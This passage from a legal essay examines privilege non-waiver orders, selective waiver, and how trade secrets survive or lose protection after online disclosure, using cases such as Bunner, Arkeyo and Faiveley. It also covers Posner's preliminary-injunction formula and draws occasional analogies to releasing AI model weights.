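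Judge Graham of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio upheld her decision in *irth Solutions, LLC v. Windstream Communications LLC* (2018). Windstream argued that because the email didn't mention precautions, the parties owed each other none. Graham answered that parties who want to remove the safeguard of reasonable care have to make that clear. He also noted that the same email required each side to list the documents it was withholding as privileged, so both must have expected a privilege review.

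The ruling gives too little weight to the parties' own words. Rule 502(b) already protects careful holders, so an agreement that protects only them adds very little, and lawyers who write that inadvertent production "does not operate as a waiver" presumably want more than that. Windstream would have been in a much stronger position if the agreement had included one sentence stating that privilege survives regardless of the care taken.

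### When the other side objects

Amazon's success against the FTC depended on an order that both sides had accepted. In 2026 two federal judges refused to issue non-waiver orders because the opposing party objected.

The first refusal came on April 30, in *Medal v. Amazon.com Services*, after the parties had exchanged six drafts over more than a year. The court in western Washington held that "a litigant cannot be forced into a Rule 502(d) order", and said that Amazon had cited no case in which a judge had imposed one. Berman (2026), in *Court Refuses to Enter Fed.R.Evid. 502(d) & “Clawback” Order Without Agreement*, disagrees and cites rulings from Kansas (2010) and Ohio (2024) in which judges held that they could impose such an order. The result in *Medal* may therefore be partly due to Amazon's failure to cite such rulings.

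On July 10 Judge John Bates reached the same result in Washington, D.C., in a large case about alleged kickbacks in administering class-action settlements. The defendants wanted privilege to survive any disclosure, however careless. Bates knew that many courts had model orders allowing this but thought them appropriate only when both sides agree. According to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026), he worried about "belated clawbacks", in which a party takes back a document after its opponent has built a motion or deposition around it.

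The text of the rule gives little support for requiring consent. Subdivision (d), unlike subdivision (e), does not mention agreements, and the drafters wrote that "party agreement should not be a condition" of enforcing a court's order. In its statement of intent, Congress contemplated orders that a judge makes without being asked. Favro, in *Addressing the Shifting Landscape for Rule 502(d) Non-Waiver Orders*, calls refusals to issue orders without consent a minority position at best.

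Bates's worry about late clawbacks is a better reason to refuse a Rule 502(d) order than lack of consent. Under the rule, a court "may" make an order, so a judge can refuse one that would treat the other side unfairly. Favro concedes that some parties have abused these orders to retrieve documents months or years after producing them. He would address this in the order itself, for example by setting a deadline for clawbacks or separate terms for documents that someone has already used. That seems better than returning the parties to Rule 502(b) and the arguments over reasonable steps that Arena and Windstream lost.

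### Sharing with the government only

A non-waiver order also requires a pending case. Arena volunteered its documents to prosecutors nine months before they charged anyone, and Amazon gave the FTC its investigation documents before the FTC sued. Companies under investigation often want to share privileged documents with a regulator and keep them from everyone else, which lawyers call selective waiver. They hire lawyers to find out what went wrong, then give the lawyers' report to the regulator in the hope of lenient treatment.

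*Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978) concerned a report by Diversified's lawyers on whether the company kept a secret fund for bribing its customers' purchasing staff. Diversified gave the report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and one customer then sued and demanded it too. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Diversified had waived attorney-client privilege only towards the Commission. It feared that any other rule might discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate them.

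Nearly every other federal appeals court to decide the question has rejected this reasoning. In *Permian* (1981), the D.C. Circuit objected that a client should not be able to "pick and choose among his opponents". It also saw no threat to internal investigations, since a company that wants to keep its lawyers' report confidential can withhold it from the regulator. Selective waiver would help companies cooperate with the government rather than encourage openness with their lawyers, and judges have been reluctant to extend the privilege for that purpose.

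A promise of confidentiality from the government has usually not kept disclosed documents from other parties. The hospital company Columbia/HCA had such a promise from the Justice Department when it handed over internal audits of its billing, but the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2002 that private parties suing the company could obtain the audits too. Judge Danny Boggs dissented, arguing that companies that couldn't disclose only to the government would realistically disclose to nobody. If he was right, the majority's rule deprived investigators of useful evidence without helping private plaintiffs in the long run.

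The dispute depends partly on whether fear of waiver stops companies from sharing protected material with investigators, which courts are badly placed to observe. In 2006 Qwest, a telephone company, asked the Tenth Circuit to adopt selective waiver after giving investigators about 220,000 pages of protected material. The judges were not persuaded that companies needed the doctrine, given that Qwest had cooperated without being able to count on it. That is fair evidence about Qwest, but a company that withheld its lawyers' report for fear of waiver would have no reason to litigate the point, so judges mostly see companies that took the risk.

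English courts are more willing than American courts to let a holder of privilege choose who sees its documents. In *British Coal v. Dennis Rye (No 2)* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that a company that had given privileged papers to the police for a criminal investigation could still withhold them from its opponent in a civil claim. Apparently privilege can work when the holder discloses to one recipient and not others, so the American rule reflects a choice about how far privilege should extend.

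The drafters of Rule 502 considered selective waiver and dropped it. McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers* distinguishes orders that let a holder retrieve its documents from orders that let an opponent keep and use them, and argues that the second kind revives selective waiver. Some judges issue such orders anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Court Invokes FRE 502(d) to Permit Intentional Production of Privileged Materials* (2012) describes one that let a consulting firm, after a two-year dispute, knowingly hand over documents it considered privileged without waiving privilege. McGuireWoods' *How Does a Rule 502(d) Order Work?* expects other courts to respect these orders out of courtesy, even where they go beyond the rule. A company may therefore be able to share privileged documents under a judge's order and keep the privilege, which a regulator's promise would not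 preserve.

### Why a shared trade secret survives

In trade secret law, by contrast, an owner does not lose its secret by revealing it to someone "in confidence", as the Supreme Court said in *Kewanee*. A manufacturer can show a process to its employees, suppliers and licensees, and the process remains a trade secret as long as they owe a duty to protect it. That duty often comes from a written confidentiality agreement.

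A government promise of confidentiality can preserve a company's rights in secrets it discloses to a regulator, although a similar promise did not protect Columbia/HCA. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data about its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, the government promised by statute to keep trade secrets confidential, and the Court held that it might have to compensate Monsanto if it broke that promise. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the statute to permit wider use and disclosure.

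The difference fits the purpose of each right. A trade secret is valuable because its owner uses it in business, which usually means telling other people, so a rule that ended protection at the first disclosure would make most secrets worthless. Privilege protects a single relationship by keeping evidence from courts, so judges have reason to keep it narrow, and a client who shares a document widely seems to need the protection less. Trade secret law generally does not stop a court from seeing the information.

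An owner can still undo this protection with a badly written agreement. In *ECT International v. Zwerlein* (1999), a Wisconsin appeals court ruled against a software company whose employment contract barred disclosure for only one year after an employee left. The court took the limit to mean that the company did not mind disclosure after that year. Even a well-written agreement binds only the people who accept it. A stranger who knows that a recipient broke a confidence may be liable for misappropriation, but the owner must first identify the stranger. Gated access to model weights depends on the same kind of agreement.

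### Looking without taking a copy

A recipient under a non-waiver order or a confidentiality agreement has a complete copy. The legal consequences of misusing it deter people who can be identified and have something to lose, but they don't stop anyone from copying the file. Miles had both an agreement and a court order covering the Cutter memorandum, and it still reached the newspapers.

Courts have a stricter arrangement for software. In a patent or copyright dispute, one side often needs to read the other's source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. The code may be its owner's most valuable asset, and the side reading it may be a competitor. The federal court for northern California, which hears many disputes between technology companies, publishes a model order for such cases.

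The owner puts the code on a secured computer in a locked room, usually at its lawyers' office, with no connection to the internet or any other machine. The opponent's lawyers and approved experts come there to read and search it. They may not copy any of it onto a storage device, and the owner may watch them to make sure they don't. They can ask for a paper copy of a limited portion if they need it for a court filing or an expert report, and they must keep that copy locked up. They may not ask for printouts just to read the code elsewhere. The order also requires a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

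This limits what reviewers can copy, because they never hold the file. It still depends on them obeying some rules, since a dishonest expert could photograph the screen or memorise a short routine. But that expert would leave with only fragments, while someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement may have the whole program. The owner also doesn't have to trust the security of the opponent's computers, because the code is never on them.

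Inspection in a locked room cannot limit what reviewers learn and remember. The federal appeals court that hears patent cases observed in *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010) that even honest people find it very hard to keep what they have learned out of their thinking. The Californian model order therefore adds another legal consequence, barring people who have seen the most sensitive technical material from helping to write patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends.

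AI developers have used inspection for their own data. In September 2024, authors who were suing OpenAI over its use of their books agreed to examine its training data in a secured room at its San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. In a parallel case in New York, OpenAI gave newspapers' lawyers access to machines on which they could search the data. In November, the lawyers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased results from one of the machines and that they had lost many hours of work. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested. Inspection gives the owner much better control over copying, but it makes the opponent's review slower and less independent, because reviewers who are not allowed a copy have to work with the tools, opening hours and equipment that the owner provides.

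## How publication ends a trade secret

The owner of a trade secret can share it under confidentiality agreements without losing legal protection. But people who find the information on a public website have not agreed to keep it confidential, and the owner usually does not know who they are. If enough of them find it, the legal protection ends. Courts have disagreed about how much exposure is enough.

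### What the owner has to prove

Most American states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute whose definition of a trade secret closely resembles the federal one. An owner who sues must show that the information is valuable because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it, and that the owner made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The owner must also prove misappropriation, for example that the defendant stole the secret or used it with reason to know that someone else had stolen it.

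Once a thief posts a secret online, competitors can read it, so secrecy no longer gives the information any value. The posting does not make the owner's earlier precautions any less reasonable.

Rowe points out that, according to the official comments on the uniform act, information can be "generally known" even if the general public does not know it. On her reading, it is enough that one person who could profit from the information knows it, not counting anyone the owner told in confidence. California has dropped "readily ascertainable" from its definition, although a defendant there can still argue as a defence that the information was easy to find out. The two tests tend to merge online, because a competitor who can find a page can read it.

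In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court explained why disclosure ends a trade secret. If an owner discloses a secret to people with no obligation to protect it, the Court said, "his property right is extinguished". Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data, and after disclosure it could still have used them to develop new products or to register its pesticides abroad. The Court considered those uses irrelevant because Monsanto's right was a right to exclude others, and its value lay in the competitive advantage of being the only company with the data.

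### The Scientology documents

Federal judges first had to apply this rule to the internet in 1995, when former members of the Church of Scientology posted its confidential course materials. The Religious Technology Center, which the Church had set up to protect those materials, sued several people over the postings.

Arnaldo Lerma had taken his documents from a court file. Another former member had attached 69 pages of them to an affidavit in 1993, and the file stayed open to the public for about 28 months. After the court refused to seal it, the Church sent someone to sign the file out every day to keep others from reading it. Lerma posted the documents online, and the *Washington Post* quoted from them. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), Judge Brinkema ruled for the newspaper. The documents had been online for ten days, which she thought made them "effectively part of the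 public domain, impossible to retrieve". She also held that someone who merely downloads a secret has done nothing wrong and is not liable, though the person who first posted it may be. The case is a poor test of what an internet posting does by itself, since anyone who reached the court file before the Church did could have read the documents there.

Judge Whyte of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Com* (1995). Erlich, the defendant, had posted Church writings to a newsgroup, an online discussion board, and said that eight of them had already appeared online anonymously. Whyte believed that whoever posted them first had probably obtained them improperly, but found that they had still lost their secrecy because more than 25 million people could have read them.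 He did not think a temporary newsgroup posting was equivalent to publication in a major newspaper, but he thought the Church's would-be competitors were likely to look there.

Erlich could defend himself by pointing to a stranger's postings but not his own. This rule stops a wrongdoer from benefiting by publishing a secret himself, but it gives the next person who uses the secret a complete defence. Whyte was uncomfortable with this result and partly withdrew from it in January 1997. According to Rowe, he now thought it an "overly broad generalization" that posting a work online destroys the secret. In his view, courts should consider the circumstances of the posting and weigh the owner's interests against competition and the rights of innocent people who found the material. He granted the Church a preliminary injunction because the question was open again. He gave no weight to its surveys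 showing that the public did not know the writings, since it had not surveyed its competitors.

### DeCSS and the 66 letters

The fullest judicial treatment of a secret spreading online came from a California case about DVDs. People can copy a digital film without losing quality, so the film industry scrambled its DVDs with a system called CSS. The industries involved set up the DVD Copy Control Association to license the unscrambling keys to makers of DVD players, who had to promise confidentiality. Apparently nobody had a licence for computers running Linux, a free operating system, so Linux users could not play DVDs.

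On October 6, 1999, DeCSS, a program that removed the CSS scrambling from DVDs, appeared online in machine-readable form. The source code followed about three weeks later. The DVD Copy Control Association believed that Jon Johansen, who lived in Norway, had written it by taking apart the software of Xing, a licensee whose terms of use prohibited this. According to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), programmers on the news site Slashdot had been discussing how to break CSS since at least July. One had advised the others to download the code and spread it widely before anyone settled the legal position.

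The film industry's lawyers learned of DeCSS on October 25. Between November 4 and November 23 they sent 66 letters to website operators and hosting companies demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites came down. Johansen removed DeCSS from his site around November 8, but a link to it was back a month later. The association sued on December 27. By then it had counted at least 118 web pages, in 11 states and 11 countries, that had displayed DeCSS or linked to it, and about 93 of them still did. The lawsuit encouraged more copying. Programmers handed out disks at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for new ways to spread it.

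The trial judge refused an emergency order but granted a preliminary injunction on January 21, 2000. It barred the defendants from posting or distributing DeCSS, but not from linking to it. He reasoned that ending a secret's protection once it was posted online would encourage thieves to post what they had taken "as quickly as possible and as widely as possible".

Andrew Bunner, one of the defendants, appealed. He said he had posted DeCSS because other Linux users would find it useful, and that he had no information suggesting it contained trade secrets. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that the injunction did not violate his right to free speech, assuming that trade secret law justified it. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether trade secret law justified the injunction.

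### Why the injunction fell

The appeals court reversed the injunction in February 2004. The association had to show that CSS was still secret on the day Bunner posted DeCSS, because otherwise he had not disclosed a secret. It had no evidence of when he posted it, and none of the 66 letters had gone to him. It also had to show that CSS was still secret when the judge issued the injunction, because an order against disclosure cannot protect a secret that no longer exists. The evidence suggested that CSS was no longer secret by then, since news sites were already reporting in the first week of November that readers could download the program for free.

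According to the California Court of Appeal, a trade secret posted online may stay protected if the posting is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" so that the secret does not become generally known to potential competitors or others who could profit from it. DeCSS failed this test because an eager audience copied it so quickly.

A criminal case from New York shows what a limited posting might look like. In *United States v. Genovese* (2005), prosecutors charged a man with selling Microsoft source code that he had found online after someone else took it. He argued that he could not have known it was still a trade secret. But he had told buyers that they would have to "look hard" to find it elsewhere, and they had paid him. The judge inferred that the code still had value and was not generally known, as Rowe recounts. Few people pay for a file they can easily get for free,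 as they could with DeCSS, so a market price is good evidence of secrecy.

The association also argued, more ambitiously, that anyone who republished CSS knowing of its improper origin should be liable, however many others already had it. The court doubted that the evidence showed an improper origin at all, because reverse engineering is lawful in itself. But its main objection was that this theory could make members of the public liable for telling each other what they had already read in the newspapers, since almost everyone who hears about a widely publicized leak also hears that someone acted improperly. The court wrote that this "is not what trade secret law is designed to do".

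The trial judge had worried about rewarding thieves, and the appeals court replied that the person who first took a secret can still owe damages after publication. The judges admitted that the case was unusual. A competitor who steals a secret normally wants to keep it from everyone else, as the owner does, but the people who posted DeCSS wanted everyone to have it.

The ruling is narrower than its reputation. It concerned a preliminary injunction, and the court stressed that a trial might have produced different facts. The court said only that CSS "may have lost its trade secret status". It also wrote that hundreds of sites had posted the program before the lawsuit, although the association counted at least 118 pages, some of which only linked to it. The exact number probably made no difference, because anyone who wanted a copy could get one from the 93 pages, in several countries, that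 had posted the program.

### When the owner posts the secret

The association had kept CSS confidential for nearly three years before someone else released it. An owner who posts its own secret is in a much weaker position, as Arkeyo learned. Arkeyo wrote software for Cummins Allison's coin-counting machines and resold the machines, with the software, to a British bank. Arkeyo and Cummins had a confidentiality agreement. In January 2016 Arkeyo emailed Cummins to say it had put the software on its website, where it stayed for fifteen months. Arkeyo then accused Cummins of misappropriating the software.

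In *Arkeyo, LLC v. Cummins Allison Corporation* (2017), Judge Brody refused a preliminary injunction to a company that had put its software online without a password, encryption or confidentiality notice. Arkeyo said that no page linked to the download and no search engine would find it, but the address ended in "new_software", which anyone could have guessed. It also said that most of the files were in machine code, which people cannot read. A free program could translate them back into readable code, and Brody compared the argument to posting a secret in French and claiming that English speakers could not understand it. A competitor could also have run the software without reading the code, and the download included installation instructions.

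Judge Brody ruled that Arkeyo had failed to make reasonable efforts to keep the software secret. Under the Illinois statute that was enough to defeat the claim, so Cummins did not have to show that any competitor had downloaded it. Brody took her main comparison from privilege law. A Virginia court had held that an insurer waived privilege by leaving its claims file on an unprotected file-sharing site for six months, which the court likened to leaving the file on a bench in a public square. The injunction in *Bunner* failed because copies had spread, but a careless owner can lose its rights even when the only proven download is its opponent's.

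If a developer left model weights at a guessable web address, it could not successfully argue that they were still secret because nobody can read them, since people can run weights without reading them.

Later courts have applied the same definition to other disclosures. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a software company's claim to proceed because the company said it had required its employees to sign confidentiality agreements. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* quotes the court as saying that reasonable measures depend on the secret and its context. Arkeyo also had confidentiality agreements, but they could not bind visitors to its website.

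Patents are the clearest example of owners publishing their own secrets. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reversed a jury's verdict over designs for cosmetic implants because published patents had already disclosed the designs. IP Update's *Patent disclosure erases trade secret protection* concludes that public disclosure can end protection permanently. The owner also claimed a list of surgical instruments as a trade secret. According to Litigator Tracker's *Trade Secret Litigation*, that claim failed because the owner had emailed the list without marking it confidential.

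### Publishing part of a secret

A trade secret often combines elements that are separately well known, and publishing some of them does not necessarily end protection for the whole. In *Netcom*, newspapers had printed fragments of the Church's materials before Erlich posted anything. Judge Whyte thought the materials' value might depend on having the complete courses, in which case the fragments would not have destroyed that value. But the Church had defined its secrets so vaguely that he could not tell whether this was so.

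Under two 2025 rulings, disclosing parts of a trade secret does not necessarily destroy it. Ford argued that InterMotive's trade secret was generally known because earlier publications, taken together, disclosed every element of it. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) reports that the court rejected this argument because no single source disclosed the combination. The August issue explains that a combination can remain secret even if its elements are generally known. In the second case, the drug industry's trade association challenged an Oregon law that could make companies' pricing information public. It could not show that every disclosure would destroy the value of its members' secrets, because the state might release only part of the information.

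An owner who relies on this argument has to say exactly what is still secret. The Seventh Circuit ruled against a company called NEXT, which had listed dozens of software modules and described what they did but not how they did it. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) quotes the court's objection that this made it "impossible to distinguish" the secret parts from the known ones. After a partial leak, an owner therefore needs a good record of both what the secret included and what got out.

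### Rowe's proposal

Courts have left it unclear how brief or obscure a posting must be for a trade secret to survive it. In 2007, Rowe proposed a test for this called sequential preservation, which she expected to save only a few owners' secrets.

Besides *Smith*, she drew on other privilege cases about stolen and leaked papers. In a 1979 case, a former employee of the company Berkley had stolen privileged documents, which were headed to a grand jury. A federal judge in Minnesota first applied the old rule that privilege does not cover stolen papers, but on reconsideration he held that a client who had taken reasonable precautions kept the privilege. In 1993 an Arizona judge protected a government agency's legal memorandum for similar reasons after someone leaked it to the *Washington Post*. Both judges considered how careful the holder had been, and neither treated theft or publicity as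 decisive.

Under Rowe's test, a judge begins by asking whether the information was a trade secret before it went online. If the owner had not protected it properly, the claim fails there. The judge then considers three factors:

- **Time and action.** The posting should have lasted no more than about 24 to 48 hours, and the owner should have acted within 24 to 48 hours of discovering it, for example by writing to the host or going to court.
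- **Extent of disclosure.** A members-only site is better for the owner than a popular public one, unless its members are the very people who would profit from the secret. It also helps if only part of the secret got out.
- **The recipient's reason to know.** The judge asks whether the person now holding the information knew, or should have known, that it was someone else's trade secret. A confidentiality label on the file is useful evidence, as is a prompt warning from the owner.

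The judge considers the factors in order, so if the first two show that the secret is gone, the judge never reaches the recipient's state of mind. People who repeat what is already public therefore cannot be liable, whatever they know about its origin, which avoids the problem that worried the court in *Bunner*. Rowe would treat accidental and criminal postings alike. She also thought owners had a duty to watch the internet for leaks and should react to one as a parent would to a missing child.

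She designed her opening example, the stolen source code for an unreleased operating system, to pass. An employee posted the code on a members-only site with the company's confidentiality label still attached. The company found the post within six hours, and the site's operator removed it immediately. The table compares that post with one that other sites copied and kept online for a month.

| Step | Posting removed after six hours | Posting copied elsewhere for a month |
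|---|---|---|
| Trade secret beforehand? | Yes, the company guarded the code closely | Yes, on the same facts |
| Time and action | Well within 24 to 48 hours | Far too long, even if the owner acted at once |
| Extent of disclosure | The complete code, but on a members-only site with one known download | The complete code, available to anyone interested |
| Recipient's reason to know | The downloader advertised the code as "jacked from inside" | The judge does not reach this step |
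| Result | Injunction against the downloader | No trade secret left to protect |

*Bunner* would probably produce the same results, because a six-hour posting on a small site is about as transient and obscure as postings get. Rowe adds an order of questions and a rough deadline, which would make cases easier to predict. But the judge needs to know who has a copy, and the number of hours is only a substitute for that. A file can spread in an hour if people are waiting for it, as they were for DeCSS, or sit unread for a month. The company in her example knows of one download, and only because the downloader advertised. If fifty other members had quietly kept copies, the judge would see the same evidence.

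Rowe applied her test to *Bunner* and agreed with the result. She faulted the association for waiting two months to sue. That is a little unfair, because she accepts a demand letter as prompt action, and the first letters went out ten days after the lawyers learned of the program. But ten days is still too slow under her test, and the association would also have failed on the extent of disclosure because so many copies were online.

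The privilege cases support Rowe's proposal less than she wanted, because no ruling can restore a competitive advantage once every competitor has the secret. Her own test reflects this by requiring that the information has not spread far. The courts' focus in privilege cases on what the owner did before and after the leak does carry over to trade secrets.

### Nevada's statute

Nevada's legislature went further than Rowe. In 2001 it passed *Senate Bill No. 50*, under which a misappropriated secret that someone posts online "shall be deemed to remain a trade secret" if the owner obtains a court order for its removal within a reasonable time after discovering the posting. The secret must then actually be removed from the internet within a reasonable time after the order. The provision was still in force in the April 2026 version of Nevada's *Trade Secrets (Uniform Act)*.

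The statute would not help the company in Rowe's example, because the site's operator removed the code when asked, without a court order. The company would have to rely on the ordinary definition, under which a six-hour posting may well not end the trade secret. An owner can therefore qualify for the statute's protection if it has to sue to get the material removed, but not if the operator cooperates quickly.

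The opposite problem arises when other sites have been copying a secret for a month. If the owner goes to court promptly and every site eventually obeys, the statute treats the information as secret even if thousands of people have downloaded it, and those who know where it came from could be liable for using it. That comes close to the general liability that the California court refused to impose in *Bunner*. But if a single foreign site ignores the order, the secret is still on the internet, and on a literal reading the statute gives the owner no protection. The association could not have met the requirement to get DeCSS off the internet.

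Rowe thought the law "not well grounded" and warned that such legislation could undermine the general principles of trade secret law. She argued that constitutional and patent law both disfavor restricting the use of public information. The First Amendment generally prevents courts from restraining people who publish what is already public. Under the Supreme Court's patent decisions, anyone may use ideas in general circulation unless a valid patent covers them, and a state cannot use trade secret law to remove them from public use. These objections are strongest where many people already have the information. They are weak where a Nevada owner gets a court order and has the information completely removed within a day or two, before competitors notice, but that owner would probably still have a trade secret without the statute.

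## Court orders that stop a disclosure before it happens

By the time a California judge ordered Andrew Bunner to stop posting DeCSS, the information in it was probably no longer secret. An owner who learns of a planned disclosure can ask for a preliminary injunction while the information is still secret. The judge must then decide before trial, on incomplete evidence. If the judge refuses the order and the owner later proves its case, no judgment can make the information secret again. But an order granted to an owner who later loses will have stopped someone for months from doing what they had a right to do.

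In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) argues that the main purpose of a preliminary injunction is to keep the court's options open. One of his examples is an owner who sues for a permanent order against disclosing a trade secret. If the defendant can disclose the secret during the lawsuit, the permanent order may be worthless by the time the court is ready to issue it.

### The cost of each mistake

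Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned the judge's problem into a formula. The case had nothing to do with secrets. Hospital Products, a small manufacturer of surgical staplers, had tried to drop its American distributor, and the trial judge ordered it to honour the contract until trial. Posner, writing for the majority of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order. He said that a judge should choose the course that "will minimize the costs of being mistaken", and should therefore grant an injunction only if

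P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

- P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, so 1 − P is the probability that the defendant will.
- Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction.
- Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. If either decision would harm outsiders, the judge adds that harm to the matching side.

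The calculation counts only irreparable harm, meaning harm that the court cannot make good after trial, whatever the reason. The plaintiff normally has to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong, so Hd excludes losses that the bond would cover. The distributor had posted $5 million. Its own threatened loss was also only money, on a stock of unsold staplers worth at least $10 million. Posner still considered that loss irreparable, mainly because Hospital Products was insolvent and would probably not have been able to pay damages.

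Suppose a company asks a judge to stop a former employee from publishing a secret manufacturing process. The judge thinks the company has a 30% chance of winning at trial. Publication would do the company 100 units of irreparable harm, and having to wait until trial would do the employee 20. The expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction is 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the expected harm from wrongly granting it is 0.7 × 20 = 14, so the judge should grant it even though the company will probably lose at trial.

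Now suppose someone else has already put the process online, so the employee's copy would add only 5 units of harm. The expected harm from wrongly refusing the order falls to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, while the expected harm from wrongly granting it is still 14. The judge should refuse, even though the company's legal case is as strong as before.

Rearranging the formula gives the chance of winning that a plaintiff needs, which is Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd):

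| Situation | Hp | Hd | The plaintiff's chance of winning must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still secret, and waiting costs the defendant little | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Still secret, but the order would hurt the defendant equally | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Still secret, but the order would hurt the defendant far more | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Already public | 5 | 20 | 80% |

A plaintiff who faces permanent harm can get an order blocking disclosure with a much weaker case if waiting would do the defendant little harm, but not if the order would do the defendant irreparable harm on the same scale.

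Judge Luther Swygert dissented, objecting that nobody could supply the numbers and that the majority had not tried to supply them for its own case. If the formula only restated the test courts already used, he asked, "why bother?" Posner had said the formula was not a new legal standard. He meant it to show how the traditional factors fit together: the plaintiff's chance of success, the harm to each side and the public interest. Douglas Laycock, a scholar of legal remedies whom Bray quotes, found it helpful for that purpose but oversimplified. In his view, each harm is a range of possible developments with changing probabilities, which no single number can represent.

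These are good reasons not to try to calculate injunctions precisely, but rough estimates are often enough. In the example, at a 30% chance of success, any harm to the company above about 47 units justifies the order. The judge could have overestimated the harm from a first publication by a factor of two and still been right to grant the order. Once the process was online, refusing the order would be a mistake only if the judge had underestimated the added harm more than ninefold.

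The estimate of P may be the least reliable part. Bray points out that judges predict the outcome before they have seen most of the evidence, and that a judge who has announced a prediction may be reluctant to abandon it. Under his approach, the plaintiff would have to raise a serious legal question, and the judge would then concentrate on the harms. That would be hard on defendants if every order lasted until trial, so he wants more orders to have expiry dates and the parties to suggest milestones at which the judge should reconsider. A judge can change or end a preliminary injunction at any time, and learns more about the case as it proceeds. Because nobody can revise a disclosure in the same way, waiting to learn more also has some value for a developer deciding whether to publish weights.

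### Whether losing a secret is always irreparable

In *FMC Corporation v. Taiwan Tainan Giant Industrial Co., Ltd* (1984), the Second Circuit reversed a trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction, remarking that a trade secret "once lost is, of course, lost forever". Frederick Fierch had supervised production shifts for FMC's insecticide Furadan, and later its international sales, and had promised not to divulge what he learned. After leaving FMC, he apparently went to work for a Taiwanese competitor, and he wrote to its prospective customers promising to apply his FMC experience.

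Before making that remark, the judges found that FMC was likely to win. They also worried that the lawsuit was making it hard for Fierch to earn a living from his ordinary expertise, so they called for a narrow injunction and told the trial court to hold the trial as soon as practicable. A quick trial reduces the harm from a wrongly granted order without exposing the secret.

Some trial judges nevertheless took the remark to mean that proving the theft of a trade secret automatically showed irreparable harm. The same appeals court corrected them twenty-five years later, in a dispute about the brakes on New York's subway cars. Wabtec had made the brakes for twelve years under a licence to use know-how that Faiveley came to own. When the licence ended, Wabtec claimed to have worked out the design for itself, but it had relied on an employee who knew Faiveley's drawings. The trial judge thought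 Wabtec had probably misappropriated trade secrets. He barred it from showing the drawings to anyone and from taking new orders for the brakes until arbitrators in Stockholm settled the dispute.

Cabranes (2009), in *Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corporation*, agreed that Wabtec had probably taken the secrets but set the injunction aside. He wrote that courts might presume irreparable harm when a wrongdoer is likely to spread a secret or otherwise destroy its value, but should not when the wrongdoer only wants to use the secret for profit. Such a wrongdoer has the same reason as the owner to keep the secret from everyone else, and damages will often make up for the owner's lost sales. The trial judge had found that Wabtec guarded the drawings as carefully as its own and that nothing suggested they would be "lost forever".

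Writing on a trade secrets blog that month, Michael Levinson (2009) complained that the ruling had in effect given Wabtec a compulsory licence, meaning a right to use someone else's property without consent in return for payment. He has a point, because Wabtec could go on winning contracts with secrets it had probably taken, and Faiveley would have to prove its losses afterward. But the arbitrators could still order Wabtec to stop, and their order would be useful because the drawings would still be secret. Faiveley therefore did not need a preliminary injunction, on Bray's account of what one is for.

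*Trade Secrecy Injunctions, Disclosure Risks, and eBay's Influence* (2019) agrees with Cabranes that courts should not presume irreparable harm when a defendant builds on a secret without disseminating it. Other courts have been more willing to presume harm. The law firm Finnegan describes a case between two companies, Core and Spectrum, in which the Federal Circuit applied Texas law, under which a court may presume harm once the defendant has the secrets and is in a position to use them. Spectrum admitted having Core's information, so the Federal Circuit concluded that the trial judge had been wrong to find no irreparable injury.

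The same appeals court reversed an injunction in 2024 in a dispute between Insulet and EOFlow, which make wearable insulin pumps. According to the Federal Circuit (2024), the trial judge had found strong evidence that former Insulet employees kept confidential documents when they went to work for EOFlow. He thought the harm to Insulet became irreparable when EOFlow announced its planned purchase by Medtronic, a much larger company that could provide it with capital. *Trade Secret Misappropriation Preliminary Injunction Reversed* (Crouch, 2024) reports that the appeals court faulted him for defining the secrets too broadly, not sufficiently assessing irreparable harm or the public interest, and not addressing EOFlow's defence that Insulet had sued too late.

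Someone who plans to publish a secret cannot rely on *Faiveley*, because the ruling depends on the taker having a commercial interest in keeping the information secret, which the people who copied DeCSS did not have.

### Holding documents back until an appeal

A party that appeals a court order to disclose information needs a stay, which suspends the order until the appeal court has ruled. Without a stay, the party could win the appeal after the other side had read the information.

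Between 1962 and 1965 the FBI illegally wiretapped the business premises of Raymond Patriarca. The *Providence Journal* sued for the resulting documents, and a federal judge ordered the FBI to hand most of them over. He suspended the order for only a few days because he had decided that the newspaper was entitled to the documents and regarded a longer delay as a prior restraint, a court order that prevents publication in advance. The FBI and Patriarca asked the appeals court to extend the suspension.

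Campbell (1979), in *Providence Journal Company v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, granted a stay pending appeal. Once the FBI surrendered the documents, he wrote, "confidentiality will be lost for all time", and the appeal would have no purpose. A stay would only make the newspaper wait for the court's decision. Because the harms were so unequal, the FBI and Patriarca had to show only that their appeals had potential merit, not that they would certainly win. Campbell noted that the trial judge had admitted that "respectable minds might differ" about the case.

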